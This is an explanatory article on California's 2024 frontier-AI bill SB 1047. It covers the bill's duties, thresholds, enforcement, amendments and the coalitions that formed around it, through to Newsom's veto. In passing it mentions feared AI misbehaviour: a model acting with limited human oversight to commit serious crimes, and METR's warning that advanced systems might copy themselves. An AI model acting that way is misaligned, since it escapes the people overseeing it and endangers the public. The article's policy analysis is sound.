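# California's SB 1047: whom supporters and opponents trusted to govern frontier AI

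## What would SB 1047 have done, and who would have held power under it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. AI researchers, technology companies and Democratic politicians were divided over it.

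Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 may have disagreed about whom to trust to govern AI or about how dangerous it was. Institutional trust is the willingness to let a body, such as a state agency, a company or a community of developers, use its own judgement over AI without outside checks. A risk estimate is a person's view of how likely, severe and imminent catastrophic harm from AI is; people in the field call the probability of the worst outcome "p(doom)". A person's risk estimate doesn't settle whom they trust. Someone may fear a catastrophe and still doubt that a state office could prevent it, and someone who thinks it remote may still accept regulation as a precaution that imposes little burden.

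In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2024) listed three premises on which supporters and opponents disagreed: whether frontier models, the most advanced of their day, might pose catastrophic risk at all, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether rules on misuse would work better than rules on development. Much of the argument about trust was about how the bill distributed power.

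### The duties in the final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, applies its duties to covered models. Until 2027, a model is covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model and legally becomes its developer.

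Suppose cloud computing costs $800,000 per 10^24 operations, a price invented for easy sums. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations spends $160 million, and the model is covered. A rival trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $88 million, which is over the operations threshold but under the cost threshold, so the model is not covered. If a third company fine-tunes the $160 million model, it becomes the developer of a new covered model if it uses 4 × 10^25 operations, at $32 million, but not if it uses 10^25 operations, at $8 million.

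Lesser modifications produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer keeps certain duties. The definition includes copies fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 operations or fewer only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $8 million is therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative, which looks like a drafting error.

Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency, part of the state administration, would have reset the thresholds for computing operations every year. The cost thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation, so no regulator could have extended the Act to cover a new model that cost $50 million to train.

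All the duties aim at preventing what the bill calls critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

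The bill's definition of harm excludes harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also leaves out discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, criticized the bill for that.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put protections in place against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under its control. The shutdown duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer would not control them.

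The developer must also write a safety and security protocol that sets out how it will test for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it will use, when it would shut the model down and how it may revise the protocol. The protocol must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer followed it. The developer publishes a redacted copy and shows the full version to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, on request. The bill specifies the topics the protocol must cover but leaves the content to the developer, and it names no test that a model has to pass. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported the bill, considered this a light touch.

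SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would have made the release decision itself, without needing an official's approval, and would have been accountable for that decision afterwards.

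The standard for most of this is reasonable care, the ordinary measure of negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, notes that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. For AI developers, the enrolled bill lists four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compares with the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with peers counts against a developer that lags behind them, but it also gives a company a reasonably good defence when the whole industry is careless.

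From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the Attorney General the unredacted version on request. The Government Operations Agency would have written the binding rules for auditors, but its deadline was 1 January 2027, so auditors might have had only "best practices" to guide the first audits. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

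SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose for the computing, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep those records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources. The definition covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, a rate at which 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days.

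The bill would have let employees take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and barred developers from stopping them or retaliating. Contractors, unpaid safety advisers and corporate officers would also have been protected. The protection would have applied even when no one had broken a law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and report on its contents to uninvolved directors at least quarterly.

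The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for injunctions, damages and civil penalties. Penalties against a developer could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $16 million and $48 million for the $160 million model above. These penalties would have been available only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers could not have used contracts to avoid liability, and courts could have disregarded corporate structures set up for that purpose.

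The Board of Frontier Models, one of two new public bodies in the bill, would have had nine members from January 2026. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two further members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them at will, so a governor could have removed a majority of the board. The board's one stated power was to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect.

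The other body, a consortium of 14 members, would have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. That part of the bill would have taken effect only once the legislature funded it in a budget.

| Provision | Who decides first | Who can check or overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | Developer, which estimates the cost; the Government Operations Agency resets operation counts from 2027 | Board approves new counts; a court decides disputes |
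| Content of the safety protocol | Developer | Auditor; Attorney General, who can read it unredacted |
| Whether to release a model | Developer | Attorney General, by suing; court |
| When to shut a model down | Developer, under its own protocol | Court, by injunction |
| Annual audit | Auditor, whom the developer hires | Government Operations Agency, through audit rules |
| Checks on computing customers | Operator of the cluster | Attorney General, who can demand records and seek penalties |
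| Whistleblowing | Employee | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner; court |
| Whether the developer took reasonable care | Attorney General, in choosing to sue | Court |
| Regulations and guidance | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models |
| CalCompute | Consortium, as planner | Legislature, through the budget |

Under the definition of institutional trust given above, the bill extended it to nobody, because everyone in the middle column would have had to answer to someone. But some checks were much stronger than others. The Government Operations Agency could not have issued a rule that the board rejected, whereas a developer would have needed no such approval before releasing a model and would have faced only the prospect of an audit or lawsuit later. Someone who distrusted companies could complain that they would assess their own work until something went wrong. Those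 who distrusted the state could object that an Attorney General and a court would settle the meaning of phrases such as "unreasonable risk" only after the developer had made its choice.

### From SB 294 to the veto

In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which announces planned legislation but imposes no duties. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to *Votes* (2024), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan. None of the votes LegiScan lists from early May to early July, including those in committee, drew more than one no.

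LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of the bill dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The Assembly passed the last of these 48–16 on 28 August; FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the ayes by name. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and on 29 August it voted 30–9 for the text that reached Newsom. The Senate's earlier 32–1 vote was on the spring draft.

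The bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September 2024, and he vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but did not. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although Wiener had narrowed it in the meantime. The roll calls do not record senators' reasons, but by September Google, Meta, OpenAI and a range of industry associations had mobilised against the bill despite the amendments.

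### What the August amendments changed

Wiener announced the main amendments on 15 August, after suggestions from industry, including from Anthropic, an AI company the bill would have regulated. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a 2 April hearing describes the 20 March draft, and comparing that draft with the final bill shows how much changed.

The largest cut to the bill was the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office inside the state's Department of Technology. Under the March draft it would have received developers' safety certifications, written standards, accredited outside certifiers, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have proposed jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. In the enrolled bill, the Government Operations Agency writes the guidance and the audit rules, developers file their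 statements with the Attorney General, and the bill drops the Division's other functions. The changes put the Attorney General at the centre of the scheme but removed the office that would have supplied technical advice.

Newsom's veto message obscures the bill's change from a Frontier Model Division to a Board of Frontier Models. It describes the Board as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models" (Office of the Governor, 2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee had used the same phrase in April, when the state entity in the bill was the Division. The phrase fits the Division much better than the Board, whose stated power is to approve rules.

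The enrolled bill also dropped the perjury penalty. Under the March version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had or might come close to having a hazardous capability. It certified that determination under penalty of perjury. A company that could not make one could still train the model, but under stricter safeguards. The enrolled bill still requires an officer to sign the compliance statement and bans false or materially misleading statements about the protocol, but it no longer exposes the signer to a perjury charge.

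The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the legal standard from how confident a developer could be that its model would not enable a catastrophe to how the developer had acted. A developer can take reasonable care and still be wrong, so the Attorney General would have had a harder case to prove, and courts would have had less room to hold a diligent company responsible for a bad outcome. Critics still thought the new wording was too demanding, while proponents replied that existing law already held AI developers to the same duty.

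The last of these amendments narrowed pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer for breaking the rules before any damage has occurred. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's account of the March draft, injunctions, damages and the deletion of a model were available only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, while the civil penalty had no such condition. The enrolled text put the condition on the penalty and none on injunctions. An Attorney General who found a company ignoring its own protocol, with no damage done and none imminent, could therefore have asked a court to order it to comply, but could not have collected a civil penalty. The penalty's base also shrank, from all development costs except labour to computing costs. Kohler reports that some advocates regarded the amended bill as a watered-down compromise.

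## Who supported the bill, who opposed it, and which alliances were unexpected?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its 2 April 2024 hearing on SB 1047 listed 41 organisations that had registered support and nine that had registered opposition. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups or small technology companies, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, the research group Redwood Research, student groups at Harvard and MIT, and the start-ups Elicit and Imbue. All nine opponents were business associations, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and two groups that represent technology companies, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The committee's summary mentions support from "labor organizations", but the list of supporters contains only one union body, the District Council of Iron Workers.

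None of the leading AI developers had registered on either side. They took positions over the next five months, as did most of the well-known supporters and opponents. The table lists the main ones on each side by the time of the veto.

| Group | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators | Wiener and three Democratic co-authors; 46 Democrats and two Republicans in the Assembly | Assembly Republicans including Laurie Davies, Kate Sanchez and Greg Wallis; Democrats Jacqui Irwin and Kevin McCarty |
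| AI companies | Anthropic, with reservations, from August; Imbue and other start-ups | OpenAI, Meta, Google |
| Investors and entrepreneurs | Elon Musk, personally; Lionheart Ventures; Mythos Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz; Y Combinator |
| Trade associations | None on the published lists | California Chamber of Commerce; Chamber of Progress; TechNet; Computer and Communications Industry Association |
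| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Ion Stoica; groups of researchers at the University of California and Caltech |
| Unions and artists | SAG-AFTRA; District Council of Iron Workers; over 120 Hollywood figures | None on the published lists |
| Civil-society and open-source groups | The three co-sponsors; Future of Life Institute; National Organization for Women; Fund Her | AI Alliance; Alliance for the Future |
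| Members of Congress | None on the published lists | Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other California Democrats |

### The three co-sponsors and their bargain

In California, a bill's sponsors are often outside groups that propose or help write it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Official documents use several versions of the last group's name, including Economic Security Project Action.

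The fullest account of how they came together is a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author favoured the bill and relied mainly on anonymous sources in the campaign for it. According to a New York Times passage quoted in the post, Wiener got the idea after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The post credits the co-sponsors with much of the bill's detail.

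The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, was mainly worried about catastrophe. In May 2023 it had organised a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The center's submission to the Senate committee cited that statement. It also cited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which had warned that it was no longer obvious that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

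Teenagers founded Encode Justice to give their generation a voice on AI. The group's submission asked for testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on dangerous capabilities and monitoring after release. It also stressed that the bill would not burden smaller start-ups or people who only used AI tools.

Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group, was concerned with market power. It told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models while owning other businesses in the same supply chain, which let them favour some competitors over others. The March draft therefore required large developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group also came up with CalCompute, the public computing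 cluster. The cluster was meant to let academics train useful models without asking venture capitalists for money.

The post describes the bargain only vaguely, saying that someone "apparently" made a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety advocates'. The March draft fits that account. It put the safety duties, the pricing rule and CalCompute in one bill, and made the safe deployment of large models the first subject CalCompute's planners would study.

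Economic Security California Action got less out of the deal than its partners did. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists uniform pricing among the provisions that amendments removed. It also lists the checks on computing customers, but the enrolled bill kept those. CalCompute stayed in the bill, but without guaranteed funding.

CalCompute appealed to people outside the coalition. The Chamber of Progress praised it while opposing the rest of the bill. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but worried that the draft allowed private donations to the cluster. It warned that the donors would probably be the large companies the bill regulated, and that their money could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. It asked Wiener to set limits on private donors.

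A group best known for its fear of catastrophe and a group that campaigned on economic power both distrusted the largest technology companies. People could support uniform prices whether or not they thought AI might kill people. But the coalition also shared a concern about serious harm. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said after the Assembly vote that it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable", and she also said the bill would prevent serious harm.

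### Investors, researchers and Democrats against the bill

The bill's best-known opponents began campaigning in public only after it had passed the Senate in May. In June the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter saying the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment. About a week later Wiener replied publicly to what he called inaccurate and inflammatory statements by the firm and by Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Goldman (2024), in the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Wiener compared the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told her he had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

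Part of the dispute was about who backed each side. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporters with links to effective altruism (EA) as "EA just doing EA things". EA is a philanthropic movement that devotes much attention to threats to humanity's survival. Goldman noted that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the movement. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics used it to accuse him of a conflict of interest.

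Supporters made similar accusations. The same post quotes an article complaining that members of Congress relied on an essay against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. A financial tie doesn't prove that anyone argued in bad faith. These exchanges were largely about whose advice legislators should trust and had little to do with how dangerous AI was.

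Leading AI researchers were split over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 and joined other experts in an open letter to Newsom, as Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) reported. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill, largely because he thought it would harm open-source models. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, also opposed it.

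Advocates of openness were also divided. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who co-founded Creative Commons to make creative work easier to share, supported the bill, while the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, opposed it. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which develop or distribute open software or models, wrote to Wiener that the definitions were still vague and the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. They did not go as far as demanding a veto. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable matched the company's earlier positions.

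In the state legislature, members mostly divided along party lines. Republicans withheld support even before the bill had much organised opposition. When the Assembly's privacy committee considered it on 18 June, all eight Democrats voted for it and none of the three Republicans voted. LegiScan's *Roll Call* for that hearing marks the three as absent, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows all three voting for two other bills that day, so they probably chose not to vote on this one. They also did not vote on SB 942, a bill requiring companies to disclose AI-generated content.

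The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill by 11 to 3 on 15 August, according to FastDemocracy. In the full Assembly on 28 August, two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for it. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, voted against it, although she had voted for a stronger version in the privacy committee in June.

The official final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, but published counts vary. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported 49–15 in the Assembly in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in the Senate in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9 in the Assembly. These are probably early tallies, from before some members had added or changed their votes.

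The bill's most prominent Democratic opponents were in Congress. In mid-August eight of California's House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued her own statement. Khanna represents much of Silicon Valley and belongs to the party's left wing. He and Pelosi were on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and most of the Republicans who voted in the Assembly.

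San Francisco's Democratic politicians split over the bill, though they answered to many of the same voters. Wiener, its author, represented the city in the state Senate, and both of the city's Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, voted for it. Pelosi, who represented the city in Congress, and Mayor London Breed opposed it.

### The AI companies divide

The companies that SB 1047 would have regulated took different positions on it. Imbue, a start-up that had registered its support by April, described itself as one of the few companies that might one day develop a covered model. In a letter quoted on the sponsors' campaign site, *Support for SB 1047*, Imbue said the bill struck an appropriate balance between innovation and risk. Larger companies had more immediate reason to expect the bill's duties to apply to them.

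Anthropic was the only large developer that became more favourable to the bill during 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview in June that such legislation was premature and that the industry should first reach a consensus on safety policies. On 21 August, after Wiener had adopted some of the amendments Anthropic had proposed, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and some provisions still concerned him.

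OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, in a letter to Wiener saying that the federal government should regulate AI safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, so the letter was consistent with his request in that both called for federal regulation. Google also opposed the bill, and Microsoft proposed amendments. Meta repeated its opposition after the final vote, calling the bill "well intended" but not ready to become law (CalMatters, 2024).

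Some employees disagreed with their employers about the bill. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's AI company xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting it.

Chun and colleagues get this split wrong in the list of supporters and opponents at the end of their paper. They list OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters and Meta and Google as opponents, but OpenAI also opposed the bill, so three of the four companies were against it. The same list calls Scott Wiener "Anthony" and describes Pelosi, a member of the House, as a senator.

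The mistake about OpenAI matters because Chun and colleagues conclude that opinion was roughly split within large corporations, among leading researchers and among politicians of both parties. Their conclusion holds up well for researchers but not for the large AI developers. Their list of politicians also gives it little support, because all four are Democrats.

OpenAI, Meta and Google, three of the biggest AI developers, opposed the bill, which makes it hard to argue that it was their project. Critics had suspected that big AI companies wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten argues that the three companies' opposition proved these critics exactly wrong. That goes too far, since a large company may dislike a law that would still hurt its smaller competitors more.

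### Musk, the actors' union and the women's groups

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. Astral Codex Ten counts xAI as a supporter because of this, but Musk was giving his own opinion, which is not a reason to list the company. Chun and colleagues more accurately list him as an individual entrepreneur. He did have a link to the campaign through Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety.

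Musk's endorsement was useful to supporters because opponents had portrayed the bill as an attempt by overbearing Democrats to crush progress, and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, that description was hard to apply to him. His endorsement was more striking because it came five days after OpenAI, which he had co-founded, came out against the bill.

In September SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents film and television performers, wrote to Newsom asking him to sign the bill. The National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which works to elect women in California, also sent him letters supporting it. Later that month more than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and J. J. Abrams, signed an open letter with the same request.

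Some of the performers' reasons differed from the sponsors'. Astral Codex Ten describes the union's letter as reading like a protest against AI that copies performers' voices and takes their jobs. SB 1047 offered no direct remedy for either, since neither counted as a critical harm. The blog saw a more specific interest in existential risk in the later open letter. It also names Hollywood supporters who cared about that risk, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom it describes as a long-time effective altruist.

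Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, wrote in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the union and that they knew little about catastrophic risk. He said some dismissed the risk but supported the bill anyway because they disliked AI. If he is right, this would fit the claim that trust mattered more than risk estimates. But Ball was describing his opponents, and he offered no survey of the signatories.

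Two socialist magazines also supported the bill, which surprised Astral Codex Ten's author, who had expected the left to reject any alliance with AI safety advocates. Some socialists had accused those advocates of exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise the industry's products. The author suggests that the fight over SB 1047 weakened that suspicion by showing that safety advocates would oppose tech billionaires. *Jacobin* described the dispute as one between capitalism and humanity.

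Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, gave a different reason for changing his mind. He had regarded most claims about AI's power as hype until he used the tools and found them impressive. He then took seriously the possibility that they could help someone engineer a pandemic or carry out a massive cyberattack. He also objected that "institutions over which we have no control" were putting the public at risk. His higher estimate of the risk and his distrust of the companies led to the same conclusion.

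## Why did supporters want legal duties instead of company promises?

By the time SB 1047 reached the Assembly, the largest AI companies had already promised to do much of what it would have required, but no law obliged them to do it. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House they would test their systems for safety before release and guard their models' weights against theft. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

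Supporters concluded that the bill would add little burden for the companies, which claimed to be doing most of what it required already. They also argued that people had reason to doubt a company's promise if it fought a law requiring it to keep that promise.

Two days after OpenAI came out against the bill, two of its former employees wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, said AI developers had "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that the law would make companies show the public that they were keeping those commitments, and hold them accountable if they weren't. They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it, which they said raised questions about how strong OpenAI's commitments were.

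The promises and the bill overlapped on testing, security and a published safety plan. But neither set of promises included the bill's signed compliance statements, its deadline for reporting incidents or the Attorney General's access to the full safety plan, which would have let someone outside the company check its work.

### The professors' letter

On 7 August, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, four professors wrote to the same officials and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). One of the four, Stuart Russell, wrote a standard textbook on AI.

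The professors answered the claim that the bill would drive start-ups out of California by pointing out that large developers had already voluntarily agreed to many of its measures. But later in their letter they argued that the public could not rely on these voluntary commitments while companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". They wrote that aircraft and medicines had become safe because industry and governments worked to make them safe, and that the results were horrific when regulators let Boeing regulate itself.

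The professors' comparison with Boeing is in tension with their argument, elsewhere in the letter, that the bill was light because it relied on companies to assess themselves. Under SB 1047, developers would have judged their own models, much as Boeing judged its own aircraft. The two arguments are consistent only if outside checks, such as audits, lawsuits and whistleblowers, would have made that self-assessment more honest.

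Supporters also wrote that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This argument works for the penalties, because a harmless model would be unlikely to cause the damage that triggered them. But a company that was sure its models were harmless would still have had to pay routine costs for auditors, records and lawyers.

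Besides distrusting the companies, the professors described the risks as "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, and thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. Bengio doubted the companies mainly because of competition. He told TIME he worried that they would not solve these problems on their own while "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization". Bengio (2024) made a similar case in an article answering Fei-Fei Li.

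### Does a penalty change a promise?

Opponents replied that adding penalties changes a voluntary practice. A company that publishes a safety policy by choice decides what the words mean, can revise them whenever it likes, and may be embarrassed if it falls short. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over the same failure, and a judge would have assessed it in hindsight.

Holding companies legally to their own safety protocols could have made them promise less. The more specific a protocol is, the more ways there are to break it, so a company's lawyers would have had a reason to keep it modest. The bill's comparison between developers' protocols would have encouraged stronger ones, but only if some developers had been willing to set a high standard.

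In their *Request for Veto* of 6 September 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers agreed that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical", but said that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Neither description fits the bill sent to Governor Newsom, which set a standard of reasonable care.

Anthropic's position is harder to dismiss because it accepted the bill while sharing some of the opponents' concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic saw transparency and pressure to invest in reducing risk as the bill's main benefits, but remained wary of overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements. A company can evidently dislike penalties without planning to break its promises. OpenAI's stated objection was that the federal government should regulate AI safety. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered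 that Congress was unwilling to pass meaningful rules, that existing federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers, and that any later federal law could override California's.

A company's refusal to be legally bound is therefore weak evidence that it meant to break its promises. Supporters argued more convincingly that outsiders had no way of knowing whether a company was keeping them. They could also argue for a law without suspecting any company of bad faith, because a law prevents a careless company from undercutting a careful one. Senator Scott Wiener's office made this argument in 2025 for SB 53, which it said would turn voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field".

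### Insiders and whistleblowers

A company's employees are best placed to know whether it keeps its safety promises. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe, and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly" develop them. They alleged that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They wrote that these incidents had caused no catastrophe, but only because no one had yet built a truly dangerous system.

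They also said that when they left, OpenAI demanded that they give up the right to criticise the company or risk losing vested equity (shares they had already earned) worth millions of dollars. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cited reporting by Vox that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to lifelong non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. In May 2024, after Vox published its story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce those terms. Supporters expected public disclosure to change companies' behaviour in roughly this way, but without Vox's reporting, the terms might have stayed in place.

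Ordinary whistleblower law would not have solved the problem, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts. If Saunders and Kokotajlo are right about India, OpenAI broke its own rules, but not necessarily any law. Experts whom Newsom convened after the veto warned in a report that actions that clearly pose a risk and violate company policies "may not violate any existing laws" (quoted in Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter*, 2025). SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers even if no law had been broken.

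The scope of that protection was disputed during the summer. A narrower version would have covered only direct employees and only breaches of the company's safety protocol, leaving out contractors and dangers the protocol had failed to anticipate. The enrolled bill kept the broader version.

In June, an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee opened with a letter in which AI employees warned about their own industry. The analysis described basic risk assessment as the least that Californians should expect of "an industry claiming to have their best interests at heart".

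The largest group of insiders publicly supported the bill on 9 September, after it had passed. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 current and former employees on a statement of support, and Tech.co counted 113. According to San Francisco Standard figures repeated by Tech.co, 37 of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

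The best-known signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, also signed.

In the passages that Axios quoted, the signatories said that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including easier access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks and adopt safeguards. The second claim counters the objection that compliance was impractical. The signatories did not accuse anyone of bad faith in those passages, but 37 people publicly contradicted their employers, and they knew how those employers tested models. They were a small, self-selected group,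 so their letter cannot show what most AI researchers thought.

### Distrust that counted against the bill

The same distrust of companies could lead someone to reject SB 1047. The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for more openness about AI, concluded that lobbying had weakened the bill too far. The complaint had some basis, since the final text no longer included the Frontier Model Division and left developers to hire their own auditors.

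Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but they still asked Newsom to sign the bill. They and the Transparency Coalition both doubted the companies but disagreed about whether a weakened check on them was worth having.

A poll taken just before the amendments suggests that many voters would have preferred the stronger bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,000 California voters on 4 and 5 August. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported these results:

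- 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 percent wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe;
- 69 percent wanted broad whistleblower protection, against 17 percent for the narrow version;
- 56 percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16 percent wanted to remove it;
- 51 percent thought companies should not be able to redact their published safety protocols, and 25 percent thought they should.

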